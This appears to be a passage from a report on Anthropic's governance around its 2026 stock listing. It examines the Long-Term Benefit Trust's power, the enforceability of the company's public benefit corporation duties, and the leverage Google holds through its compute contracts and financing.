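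### The argument that the Trust is powerless

The best-known criticism of the Trust is *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (Stein-Perlman, May 2024), which argued that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything the company's shareholders disliked.

His main evidence came from Anthropic and its lawyers. Morley and colleagues had described three ways to change the Trust's powers:

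- The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board.
- A large enough supermajority of shareholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic called the supermajority rule a "failsafe," arguing that the Trust was an experiment and someone had to be able to fix any flaws in its design, even if the trustees refused. The required supermajority would rise as the company gained experience and the stakes grew.

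Anthropic had not published the size of the supermajority. Stein-Perlman observed that outsiders therefore could not tell whether the failsafe was an emergency measure unlikely to be used or an easy way for investors to get rid of the Trust. He added that a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might own a large portion of the shares. Trustees may also avoid provoking shareholders who can abolish the Trust, even if the shareholders never use that power.

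He also asked about a clause that lets the company, and groups of shareholders who have owned enough of its equity for long enough, "enforce" the Trust. The ordinary explanation is that a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue trustees who break its rules, so Delaware law lets the trust's founding document give that right to others. They could ask a court to hold the trustees to the trust's terms, but they could not rewrite those terms.

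The clause may nevertheless matter for Google. Morley and colleagues describe the test as a percentage of the company's equity and do not mention votes. If non-voting shares count and the clause is still in force, Google would meet the test more easily than almost any other investor, because it has owned a large stake since 2023. It could then ask a court to decide whether the trustees had neglected their duty to combine the mission with profit. The case would be hard to win, because the trust's purpose gives the trustees wide room for judgment, but a threat to sue might influence them.

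### What the charters showed

Part of the criticism could be answered from Anthropic's charter, because Delaware gives a copy to anyone who asks. According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, until November 2025 changing the Trust's provisions required either 75% of the voting power or majorities of both the founders' shares and the preferred shares. Non-voting preferred stock did not count toward the 75%. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, had likewise said in 2024 that Google and Amazon owned no voting shares, so their holdings would not count toward a supermajority to rewrite the Trust's rules.

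The suspicion about Google was therefore wrong. Even if Google's and Amazon's shares had counted in the vote, the two companies could not have abolished the Trust alone, because abolition required 75% and they owned 28% of Anthropic between them at the listing. They could have blocked others from abolishing it, though, because the remaining shareholders held only 72%.

Excluding their shares also makes the threshold easier for others to reach. If the two companies own 28% of the stock and cannot vote, a three-quarters majority of the remaining 72% requires the holders of only 54% of all the stock. This figure is only an illustration, because it applies the old rule to the holdings at the listing.

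A 2024 version of the charter also required at least 75% of the directors to approve a charter amendment affecting the Trust. On a board of seven, that means six directors, so any two of the Trust's appointees could have blocked such an amendment.

In October 2026, loops read Anthropic's charter, as amended that September, and found no clause that let shareholders override the Trust. The charter allowed Class T stock to become ordinary stock only if the Trust and supermajorities of several share classes agreed. Delaware's rule on class votes also suggests that shareholders can't override the Trust, since the Trust is the only holder of Class T stock.

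This does not refute Stein-Perlman's main point, because the charter protects the Class T share and not the people who vote it. A separate contract, the trust agreement, sets the rules for the trustees. If shareholders can amend it, they can change how trustees are chosen or what trustees may do without changing the share's rights. The trust agreement was still secret, and loops concluded that any way to dismantle the Trust must be in it. An unpublished voting agreement, to which the Trust seemed to be a party, might also have limited its choice of directors.

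Anthropic filed the trust agreement on October 26, 2026, as one of the 33 exhibits Rijo lists for the draft prospectus. Stein-Perlman's complaint about secrecy had been justified for more than two years by then.

### Who can overrule the Trust now

According to Mowshowitz's reading of the draft prospectus, the founders and employees can overrule the Trust, but only together. The founders would act through their Class F share, which any four of them can control, and the employees through Class E stock.

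| Rules | Who could change or overrule the Trust without its consent | Would Google's shares count? |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 design | A supermajority of shareholders | No, according to Anthropic's general counsel |
| Charter until November 2025 | 75% of the voting power, or majorities of the founders' and preferred shares | No for the 75% vote |
| Charter of September 2026 | Nobody under the charter itself; any override lay in the trust agreement | No sign that they would |
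| After the listing | The founders and employees together | No |

The trust agreement and the new charter set the vote each group needs, and the old 75% figure does not carry over to them. Changes made with the trustees' agreement threaten the Trust's independence less than changes made without it.

Abolishing the Trust would not change the dividends, sale rights or other terms of Class N shares, so Delaware's rule on class votes would probably not give Google a vote. To overrule the Trust, Google would have to persuade both the founders and the employees. A buyer of Google's stake would get Class A votes but would still need both groups' consent.

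Employees limit the founders' power only if they are willing to vote against the founders. Many joined Anthropic because of its mission and might refuse to help remove trustees who were defending it. But they also own shares, and in a crisis they might side with the managers they work for, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

According to KSL, Anthropic has also planned for the possible loss of Class T stock, in order to "preserve long-term flexibility". Even if someone not bound by the mission obtained that stock, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. If the stock disappeared and no other rule filled its seats, the general vote would presumably decide all seven board seats, and the founders would fill them for as long as their share of that vote lasted.

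Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough of the founders have left, because it would still choose most of the directors. The trustees who matter most may therefore be successors the current trustees have not yet chosen.

### Ben & Jerry's and power without a financial stake

Some critics think the Trust has too much power. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, argue that people who can override investors but bear none of the costs may harm both the company and the cause they are supposed to protect. They call this "Ben & Jerry's risk" (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

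When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that independent directors, who would choose their own successors, could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Opponents organised boycotts, and several American states sold almost $1 billion of Unilever investments. Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion over the following months.

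In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent. Unilever later separated its ice cream business from the rest of the group. Fried sees a similar pattern at OpenAI, where directors concerned about safety dismissed the chief executive in 2023 and soon lost their own seats.

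The Ben & Jerry's case is good evidence that independent directors can lose a dispute they start, but weaker evidence of what they cost investors. Unilever's shares also dropped in January 2022, when the company was trying to buy GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business, so the boycotts cannot explain the whole fall. Gioino counts only three companies to compare, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the structure from the quality of the decisions.

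The Ben & Jerry's case also differs from Anthropic's in two ways. First, Unilever owned all of Ben & Jerry's and could sell the brand's Israeli business without the independent directors' agreement, whereas no shareholder owns all of Anthropic. Second, the Ben & Jerry's directors were protecting a brand's political reputation, where an error reduces sales, while Anthropic set up the Trust for decisions in which an error could harm people who never bought its products. If the danger is that serious, it may be reasonable for investors to accept some loss in return for having a body that can reject such decisions.

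Fried nevertheless prefers Anthropic's arrangement to OpenAI's. When he spoke to Gioino in June 2026, he understood that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the Trust and remove its directors. He expected this "kill switch" to moderate the trustees, who could push the company in one direction but would back off if investors strongly objected. Stein-Perlman had described the same effect two years earlier, but as a reason to doubt that the Trust could protect anyone.

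Fried's argument therefore supports letting someone overrule the Trust and counts against strengthening it. But the argument has fitted the company less well since the listing, because the founders and employees now hold the power to overrule, rather than outside investors. The founders do have money at stake, about $20 billion each at the listing price before they give most of it away. But they include the chief executive and the president, whose decisions the Trust exists to check. If the trustees opposed a concession to Google that these two favoured, the two executives could vote on whether to overrule the trustees, but Google could not.

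## What does public benefit corporation status require, and who can enforce it?

Anthropic's directors must weigh the company's mission alongside profit, but Delaware law lets them decide how much each should count. Only shareholders can sue them over that decision, so humanity at large, the mission's intended beneficiary, cannot. Google owns enough stock to sue.

Google's 2004 prospectus included its motto at the time, "Don't Be Evil", but Ortutay notes that the words were not legally binding. Anthropic has written its promise into its charter, where it carries duties under state law.

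### Three interests to balance

Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a short part of the state's corporation law, sets the rules. A company becomes a public benefit corporation by naming at least one specific public benefit in its charter, and ordinary corporation law governs whatever these rules don't cover.

In its prospectus, Anthropic states that its public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The company has changed the wording at least once. In its 2021 charter, which Willison (2026) quotes, it promised AI for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity".

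The directors must run the company in a way that balances:

- the shareholders' financial interests
- the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects
- the benefit stated in the charter

If Anthropic held back a model that could help both drug researchers and people trying to make weapons, it would lose sales and the researchers would lose a useful tool, but the public might be safer. Directors have to weigh these three interests, and the law sets no formula for doing so. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, point out that a board could weight the three equally, or give profit 20% and the other two 40% each. By the same reasoning, a board could give profit 90% of the weight.

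A company's charter can bind its directors more tightly. OpenAI's for-profit arm is also a public benefit corporation, and its charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. Anthropic's charter had no such requirement when Fried and Reiter examined it, before the listing.

### How far the law protects directors

A balancing decision satisfies a director's duties to the company and its shareholders if it meets three conditions. The director must be informed, which for a model release would mean seeing the test results and understanding the main risks. The director must be disinterested, with no personal stake that conflicts with the decision. The decision must also not be one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Fried and Reiter call this a very low bar, since a decision meets it if even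 one rational person would approve.

Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. Dario Amodei can therefore vote on delaying a model even if the delay might lower the value of his shares. A director who also had a paid position with a supplier could have a conflict if the decision affected that supplier.

Directors who fail the test still face little financial risk. Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Most large Delaware companies, including OpenAI's for-profit arm, have such a clause. In a public benefit corporation, balancing badly does not by itself count as disloyalty or bad faith if the director has no conflict of interest, unless the charter provides otherwise.

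### The benefit statement

A public benefit corporation must send its shareholders a statement at least every two years on how well it has promoted its stated benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards the board chose to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success.

The board therefore sets the standards and judges whether the company has met them. It does not have to hire an outside assessor or publish the statement unless the company's charter or bylaws require it. The experts Ortutay interviewed thought Anthropic had wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. For example, it could count the people who use Claude for medical research or the dangerous requests Claude refuses, and using one measure rather than the other might lead to the opposite decision.

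The statement is more useful when the board sets specific objectives. If Anthropic set an objective to have outside experts test every major model before release, shareholders could check whether that had happened, whereas an objective to "advance safety" would give them almost nothing to check.

### Dropping the status

Public benefit corporation status has become easier to give up. Delaware Code (2019) required the approval of two thirds of a company's voting stock to become a public benefit corporation or to give up that status. Delaware removed this requirement in 2020, so the ordinary rule for charter amendments now applies. The board proposes the change, and holders of a majority of the voting stock must approve it, unless the company's charter sets a higher threshold.

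This change in the law strengthened the position of Anthropic's founders. Their shares carry about 59% of the general vote, which is enough for the ordinary majority now required. Under the old rule, they would have needed other shareholders' support to reach two thirds.

They would still need the board to propose the change, and the Trust helps choose four of the seven directors. Fried and Reiter leave it unclear whether the Trust itself could veto a change to the stated benefit under the pre-listing charter. They list such a veto in a table but write elsewhere that the Trust had none. Google could not start the process and probably could not stop it, since Class N stock would likely have no vote on the change.

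### Who may sue

Shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if they own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed and worth more than $100 million, $2 million of stock is enough, since that is less than 2%.

Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83, so the threshold at that price is:

$2,000,000 ÷ $83 = about 24,100 shares

Before the listing, stockholders could sue to enforce Anthropic's public benefit duties only if they owned at least 2% of its shares, alone or together. Google already qualified with its stake of about 14%, but Fried and Reiter estimate that each co-founder owned slightly less than 2% and would have needed a partner. The listing extended the right to any stockholder or group with $2 million of stock, such as 241 people with 100 shares each. By comparison, 2% of Anthropic's more than 13 billion shares would cost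 about $22 billion.

| Possible plaintiff | Holding | Enough to sue alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.77 billion Class N shares | Yes |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 847 million Class N shares | Yes |
| A co-founder | About 240 million Class A shares | Yes |
| The Trust | One Class T share with no economic rights | No |
| A person harmed by an AI system | None | No |

Google qualifies to sue even though it has no voting rights, because the threshold depends on the number or value of a plaintiff's shares. The Trust, which exists to protect the mission, does not qualify, but its power to replace directors is a stronger remedy.

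Under the statute, directors owe no duty to outsiders merely because those outsiders would gain from the stated benefit or suffer from the company's conduct. Someone injured by a product might still sue Anthropic under other laws, but could not sue over how its directors balanced competing interests. A safety organisation with $2 million could buy shares and sue as a shareholder.

No public official enforces Anthropic's public benefit purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California can intervene if OpenAI neglects its mission, because OpenAI began as a nonprofit and they set conditions when it reorganised. They have no comparable role at Anthropic, which has always been a for-profit company.

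### What a suit could achieve

A court could declare that the board had failed in its duty, or order it to reconsider a decision made without adequate information, but the court would be very unlikely to choose a release date itself. It would also be unlikely to award damages unless a director had a conflict of interest. In a suit on the company's behalf, any damages would go to Anthropic, not to the shareholder who sued. A shareholder bringing such a suit must have already owned stock when the board made the disputed decision.

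A suit that got past the early stages could still be a burden, because Anthropic might have to hand over internal documents about its safety decisions. Those documents would be valuable to a competitor such as Google, though courts can restrict who sees them.

Delaware's courts have done little to clarify the duty. In 2022 three lawyers, including Amy Simmerman, who advised Anthropic on the Trust, wrote that there was "no case law addressing PBCs specifically". Fried and Reiter reported in May 2026 that directors still had no guidance from the statute or the courts on how to strike the balance. Any prediction about a suit against Anthropic therefore rests on the wording of the statute and on cases about ordinary companies.

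### A delayed model

Suppose a new model would earn Anthropic $1 billion a month in profit, and the board holds it back for three months of extra safety tests. The delay costs $3 billion. A shareholder with 13.4% of the company, as Google had at the listing, bears about $400 million of that and sues.

In an ordinary Delaware corporation, the claim would almost certainly fail. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted on good information, in good faith and in the company's interest. The board would argue that a dangerous model could bring lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers, which would cost shareholders more than the delay. A judge would not review whether the board had calculated those costs correctly. Anthropic would also win as a public benefit corporation, so the status makes almost no difference for a short delay with a plausible business reason.

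Public benefit corporation status matters more if the board withholds the model indefinitely and admits that shareholders will lose money even in the long run. Fried and Reiter make a similar distinction. Managers of an ordinary company can sacrifice profit for the public good if the sacrifice is modest, subtle or occasional, while managers of a public benefit corporation can do so openly, on a large scale and for years.

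A 2010 Delaware case shows the risk for an ordinary company. eBay had bought 28.4% of craigslist, a classified advertising site whose controlling shareholders ran it largely as a community service, and then launched a competing site. The controlling shareholders adopted measures to contain eBay, including a "poison pill" that made it costly for eBay to increase its stake. eBay sued, and the court struck down the pill. It held that directors of a for-profit company could not justify such a measure by a policy of deliberately not maximising the company's value for shareholders.

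Like eBay in the craigslist case, Google is a large minority shareholder that also competes with the company. But courts examine defences against a shareholder more strictly than they examine a product delay. Delaware also did not create public benefit corporations until 2013, so craigslist's directors could not argue, as Anthropic's could, that the law required them to balance shareholders' interests against a public benefit.

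The protection also covers a board that makes the opposite choice. In the last two rows of this table, a shareholder who cares about safety brings the claim.

| The board's decision | Ordinary corporation | Public benefit corporation |
|---|---|---|
| Delays the model because an accident would cost more than waiting | Claim fails | Claim fails |
| Withholds the model indefinitely and admits that shareholders will lose by it | Claim has a real chance | Claim probably fails |
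| Studies worrying but lawful test results and releases the model for the revenue | Claim probably fails | Claim probably fails |
| Releases the model without looking at the test results | Claim has some chance | Claim has some chance |

### Twitter's sale to Musk

The two legal forms differ most when a company is sold. Once the directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation decide to sell it for cash, they must seek the best price they can reasonably get. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, illustrated the problem for Ortutay with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk had offered so much more than the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate. Gadinis describes this as "the situation that the public benefit charter is trying to avoid".

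He may slightly overstate how little choice Twitter's board had. Delaware directors can reject a bid they honestly believe is too low and keep the company independent. That defence becomes hard to maintain when their own advisers value the company below the bid, as Gadinis says Twitter's did.

If Google offered to buy all of Anthropic at a large premium, the directors could refuse because they thought Google would handle the technology less safely, whereas an ordinary corporation's board would need a financial reason. Shareholder votes already make a hostile takeover of Anthropic close to impossible, so public benefit corporation status would matter mainly if some of the founders were tempted to accept an offer.

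### Permission or obligation

Critics object that public benefit corporation status permits restraint without requiring it. Fried and Reiter observe that Anthropic's directors are never required to ignore investors' interests and could always put them first. The company's stated public benefit includes developing advanced AI, which makes a challenge to the directors even harder. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei argues that building too fast is reckless but that not building the technology "deprives humanity of benefits". A board could use that argument to justify either delaying a model or releasing it.

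Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the "real test" would come when the public benefit became costly. She worries that people in Silicon Valley sincerely believe whatever they build is good for humanity. The law offers little protection against that error, since directors who are informed, disinterested and sincere will usually win in court even if they are mistaken.

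The reply is that directors under investor pressure need permission to weigh other interests against profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that Delaware law "expressly permits" its directors to balance these interests and gives the board "legal latitude". The statute requires balancing, but "permits" fairly describes how it works in practice. Only shareholders can sue, and most are more likely to complain about lost profit than about too little caution. A rule that protects directors from shareholders will therefore protect cautious directors more often than reckless ones.

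Anthropic has also warned investors, in the founders' letter in its prospectus, that it may move more slowly for safety's sake, even if this puts it at a competitive disadvantage (Vonk, 2026, *Anthropic goes public*). Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus as a whole plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, an expensive delay may surprise some buyers, although Anthropic disclosed on the cover page that its directors had to balance shareholders' interests against others.

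Legal permission does not remove the financial pressure. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Missing a target would not change the directors' legal protection, but it might make them less willing to rely on it.

Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, expects this pressure to come through the share price. He told NPR that if safety decisions hurt profits, the stock would react and investors would have reason to press the company. In earlier work with Lucian Bebchuk, which Fried and Reiter cite, he argued that directors favour shareholders because shareholders appoint them and their pay often depends on the share price. Outside investors do not choose Anthropic's directors, so the first incentive is weak. The second is strong for the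 founders on the board, who would each lose over $2 billion on paper if the shares fell 10%.

Amodei has promised that the company will take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe, and will not bend to business pressure. The balancing duty does not make that promise enforceable. If Anthropic knew such a statement was false when making it, investors who lost money might sue under federal securities law, which has no $2 million minimum. But courts often treat broad assurances like this as too vague to mislead anyone.

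Anthropic could turn some of the permission into an obligation by copying OpenAI's rule for safety decisions. But most important decisions at an AI company involve safety, so the rule might let directors disregard profit almost everywhere, and investors might pay less for the shares. Someone would also need to enforce the rule. At OpenAI, the attorneys general can do this, but Fried and Reiter doubt that even they have the will, means or political influence to do so effectively.

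The critics are right that public benefit corporation status cannot make an unwilling board cautious. But it lets directors weigh safety against profit, which helps limit Google's influence. Google has a right to sue over a costly safety decision, but little prospect of winning.

### Other listed public benefit corporations

Ortutay names three public benefit corporations that were already on the stock market: the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and Veeva Systems, which makes software for the life sciences industry. Veeva listed as a conventional company in 2013 and converted in 2021, after Delaware had dropped the two-thirds requirement. These companies show that investors will buy shares in a public benefit corporation and that a listed company can convert without losing access to the market.

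These three companies are a poor guide to how public benefit corporation status would work at Anthropic. All are much smaller than Anthropic, and their public benefits seldom conflict with their profits. Veeva's stated aims are to make its customers' industries more productive and to create good jobs, which a successful software company would largely do anyway. None of the three has had to decide whether to withhold its most valuable product because it might endanger the public.

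Anthropic also needs far more outside money than they do. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expected the company to spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it used up billions of dollars. OpenAI, the closest comparison, has a stricter charter but has postponed its listing.

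## Does reliance on Google's chips and financing give it leverage?

Google's chips give it some leverage over Anthropic, but the financing it has yet to provide gives it very little. Anthropic has enough cash to do without that financing, whereas replacing Google's computing capacity would take many months and probably cost more. Google would also lose heavily in a dispute. Its leverage would be greatest if Anthropic's sales didn't cover its bills and Anthropic had to ask for easier terms.

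### How a supplier can put pressure on a customer

A supplier can influence a customer without holding votes by delivering late, charging more when a contract comes up for renewal, serving other customers first or holding back money it has promised. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the cloud companies may put their own need for compute first, or that of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested".

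Anthropic could ignore a threat from Google to withhold chips if another company could replace them quickly at a similar price. It could also doubt that Google would follow through if doing so would hurt Google more than Anthropic or break a contract.

When chips are scarce, Google decides who gets the next batch, so it may have leverage over Anthropic without making any threats. Google loses almost nothing by favouring a cooperative customer, and doing so breaks no contract if the chips are in addition to those it has already promised.

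### The compute contracts

In April 2026 Google agreed to supply Anthropic with five gigawatts of computing capacity over five years. The industry measures data centres by the electric power they can draw, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* describes the five gigawatts as TPU capacity from Google and Broadcom, which helps Google turn its TPU designs into finished chips. Broadcom's part is about 3.5 gigawatts between 2027 and 2031, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*.

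Anthropic also has a hosting contract with Google, signed in March 2026 and amended several times by October. It commits Anthropic to spend at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033 and to pay Google any shortfall, subject to some adjustments. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) noted that the October draft of the prospectus gave a minimum of about $114.5 billion. Anthropic raised the figure a week later.

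The table compares this contract with Anthropic's other large ones. The yearly averages for the three cloud companies come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and the SpaceX terms come from Zinner.

| Supplier | Commitment | Period | Average per year | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
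| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | $6.7 billion | After a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | About $37 billion at full delivery | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

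Anthropic must spend similar minimum totals with Google and Amazon, but it has seven years to spend Google's and ten to spend Amazon's. On average, it must spend about 50% more per year with Google than with Amazon.

*Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts Anthropic's total purchase and lease commitments at $900.9 billion through 2045. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google is about 13% of that. This share understates Anthropic's reliance on Google's technology, because Anthropic also gets Google's chips, called TPUs, through other companies. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) describes a financing company that bought TPUs with about $35 billion of debt and leases them to Anthropic. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's leases with Broadcom at $161.2 billion. If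 all of the Broadcom equipment were TPUs, Google's cloud and chip designs would account for about $283 billion, nearly a third of the total.

Anthropic has also agreed to buy more TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031 from Google and other providers. It expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion but leaves the sum out of its table of commitments because the final amount depends on delivery, pricing and deployment conditions. An earlier press report said Anthropic had promised Google $200 billion over five years. That figure may include some of this capacity, but Zinner could not tell whether the two figures cover the same agreements.

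The strict exit clause in the hosting contract protects Anthropic as well as Google. If Google refused to deliver promised capacity and did not fix the failure, Anthropic could end the contract and no longer owe the rest of the $121.3 billion. A threat to cut off contracted chips is therefore weak. Google has more freedom over what the contract leaves open, which probably includes capacity above the minimum, early access to new generations of TPU and the terms of any renewal.

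### The remaining $10 billion

Anthropic has until December 2030 to request the last $10 billion of Google's April commitment. According to Zinner, the money depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. Anthropic must reach certain targets, which it says it has exceeded in the past, and Google may defer the funding tied to them. The money also depends on conditions in some of Anthropic's compute agreements with other companies. When Anthropic draws the money, Google gets shares up to its ownership ceiling of 14.99%, which Google can waive, and an interest-free note for any amount above it.

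None of the reported conditions concerns safety, model releases or governance. The revenue targets are secret, and it is not public who decides whether Anthropic has met them. This would matter more if the test were vaguer. A listed company has to publish its revenue every quarter and have it audited every year, so Google would find it hard to argue that Anthropic had missed a target it had reached.

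A revenue target can still make caution more expensive. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who had violated its usage policy supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. If Anthropic stopped serving all of them, it would lose revenue that presumably counts toward Google's targets.

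But Anthropic hardly needs the remaining $10 billion of Google's financing. By Sean's count, it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing after costs, which would bring the total to about $249 billion. Anthropic's commitments for the twelve months after September come to $70.7 billion, so the $10 billion would cover about seven weeks of them. If Google asked for a say over a model release in return for the money, Anthropic could easily refuse.

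The conditions on Amazon's remaining $15 billion steer Anthropic's business more directly than Google's do. Amazon provides the money in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity under their commercial agreements, so Anthropic has to expand its use of Amazon's data centres to get it. The reported terms of Google's financing reward sales growth, wherever Anthropic runs its models.

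### What happens if Anthropic misses a payment

Anthropic's cash makes a missed payment unlikely in the next year or two, but its commitments run much longer. EconoTimes reports that $451.6 billion of them come due before the end of 2030, about $200 billion more than the company's cash. Customers or new investors will have to cover the difference, along with staff and all other expenses.

The public terms do not show what Google could do if Anthropic failed to pay its compute bill. Rijo's list of exhibits to the October draft does not include the hosting contract. Cloud providers commonly reserve the right to suspend customers who do not pay, and Google could sue for the minimum.

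More is known about Broadcom, which has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes (promises to pay later) instead of cash for the rent on its equipment. The notes carry 9% interest in normal conditions and 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter, so a $1 billion note would grow by about $93 million in its first year at the normal rate and by about $136 million at the higher one.

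Broadcom would also lose money if Anthropic stopped paying. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reported that a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone will fund a company that buys Broadcom's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom has promised to absorb losses on the $63 billion arrangement if Anthropic defaults, so it has good reason to give Anthropic more time to pay.

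Google would probably prefer to renegotiate too, since a default would reduce the value of its stake in Anthropic. It could also gain the most influence by renegotiating. Suppose demand for Claude fell and Anthropic needed far less compute than it had promised to buy. Anthropic would have to ask Google to lower the minimum or delay payments, and Google could ask for something in return. The resulting fall in revenue could also prevent Anthropic from receiving the last $10 billion. Google would then have leverage as a creditor, even if chips were so plentiful that threatening to withhold them would have no effect.

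### How Google's money returns to Google

Google buys shares in Anthropic, which also buys computing power from Google. Critics call such arrangements circular because the money invested can return to the investor as revenue.

Suppose Google buys $100 of Anthropic stock, and Anthropic spends the whole $100 on Google's compute, which costs Google $60 to provide.

| | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
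| Google buys stock | Pays $100 and owns $100 of stock | Receives $100 |
| Anthropic buys compute | Receives $100 and spends $60 to provide the compute | Pays $100 and uses the compute |
| Result | $60 less cash, $100 of stock and $40 of reported profit | No cash left, and earlier shareholders own a smaller percentage |

In effect, Google has paid for the shares with compute. It reports $100 of sales, although no outside customer has paid yet. If people pay to use Claude, the stock may be worth the price, and the sale was as real as any other. If they don't, Google has spent $60 on shares in a failing business.

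The flow of money is only partly circular. Google invested about $30 billion in Anthropic during 2026, which is a quarter of the $121.3 billion minimum and would cover less than two years of average payments. Anthropic has to get the rest from other sources, and it already gets much of it that way. Its revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though the cloud companies are among its customers. The reported terms do not require Anthropic to spend Google's investment with Google.

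Broadcom's notes are closer to a closed loop, because Anthropic can use them only to pay Broadcom's rent and never receives the money.

The circular flow of money gives Google less leverage than it may seem to, because withholding investment would make it slightly harder for one of Google's own large customers to pay. But Google profits twice when Anthropic grows, as a supplier and as a shareholder, so it has more reason to want fast growth than an investor that sells Anthropic nothing.

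### How long replacing Google would take

No public source estimates how long Anthropic would need to move off Google's capacity, but Claude already runs elsewhere. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that assigns Anthropic's work to four kinds of chip: Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium, and graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD. Anthropic says this took "years of significant investment to build". A company with software written only for TPUs might need years to leave Google. Anthropic has already done much of that work, though some large training runs would probably be hard to move partway through.

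The main limit is therefore the supply of chips and powered buildings, and Anthropic's recent deals give some idea of how fast it can get them. In the third quarter it bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, more than Google's average quarterly minimum of about $4.1 billion. It began signing contracts with SpaceX in May 2026 and expected full delivery that December, at about $3.1 billion a month. Microsoft's capacity was due to start a year after signing. The headline figure in The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* shows how quickly Anthropic can sign contracts, but building the capacity takes longer.

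New sites take longer. Cape Fear Advisors cite a lease that the data-centre company TeraWulf disclosed in July. TeraWulf is to deliver about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus during 2027 and 2028. Anthropic would need about twelve campuses of that size to match five gigawatts.

| What Anthropic would have to replace | Rough time |
|---|---|
| A small part of Google's capacity, with short-term rentals | One to three months |
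| Capacity worth Google's average minimum, at a higher price | Six to twelve months |
| The full five gigawatts, at long-term prices | Two to four years |

These times assume that other suppliers have capacity to sell, which is far from certain. Anthropic warned in its amended prospectus that partners who depend on outside financing may deliver capacity late, in smaller amounts, at a higher price or not at all. According to Cape Fear Advisors, $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either depend on conditions such as a partner's financing or can be terminated. Anthropic would need Google more if it lost SpaceX, the largest recent source of extra capacity. SpaceX can stop supplying it on 90 days' notice from early 2027, before much of the long-term capacity arrives.

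Replacing Google's capacity could also be expensive. Anthropic says short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under long contracts, and attributes much of its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million to that cost. If Google's breach ended the contract and replacement capacity cost 30% more, for example, Anthropic would pay about $5 billion a year on top of its current average annual minimum of $16.5 billion. If Anthropic chose to leave, it would still owe Google the minimum and would have to pay the new supplier as well.

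Anthropic is trying to reduce this dependence through a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases chips in data centres that partners run only for Anthropic. This should give it more control over where its models run and protect it if a cloud company puts its own needs first. But if many of the leased chips are TPUs, Anthropic will still depend on Google to keep designing good ones and to let Broadcom supply them.

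### What Google would lose

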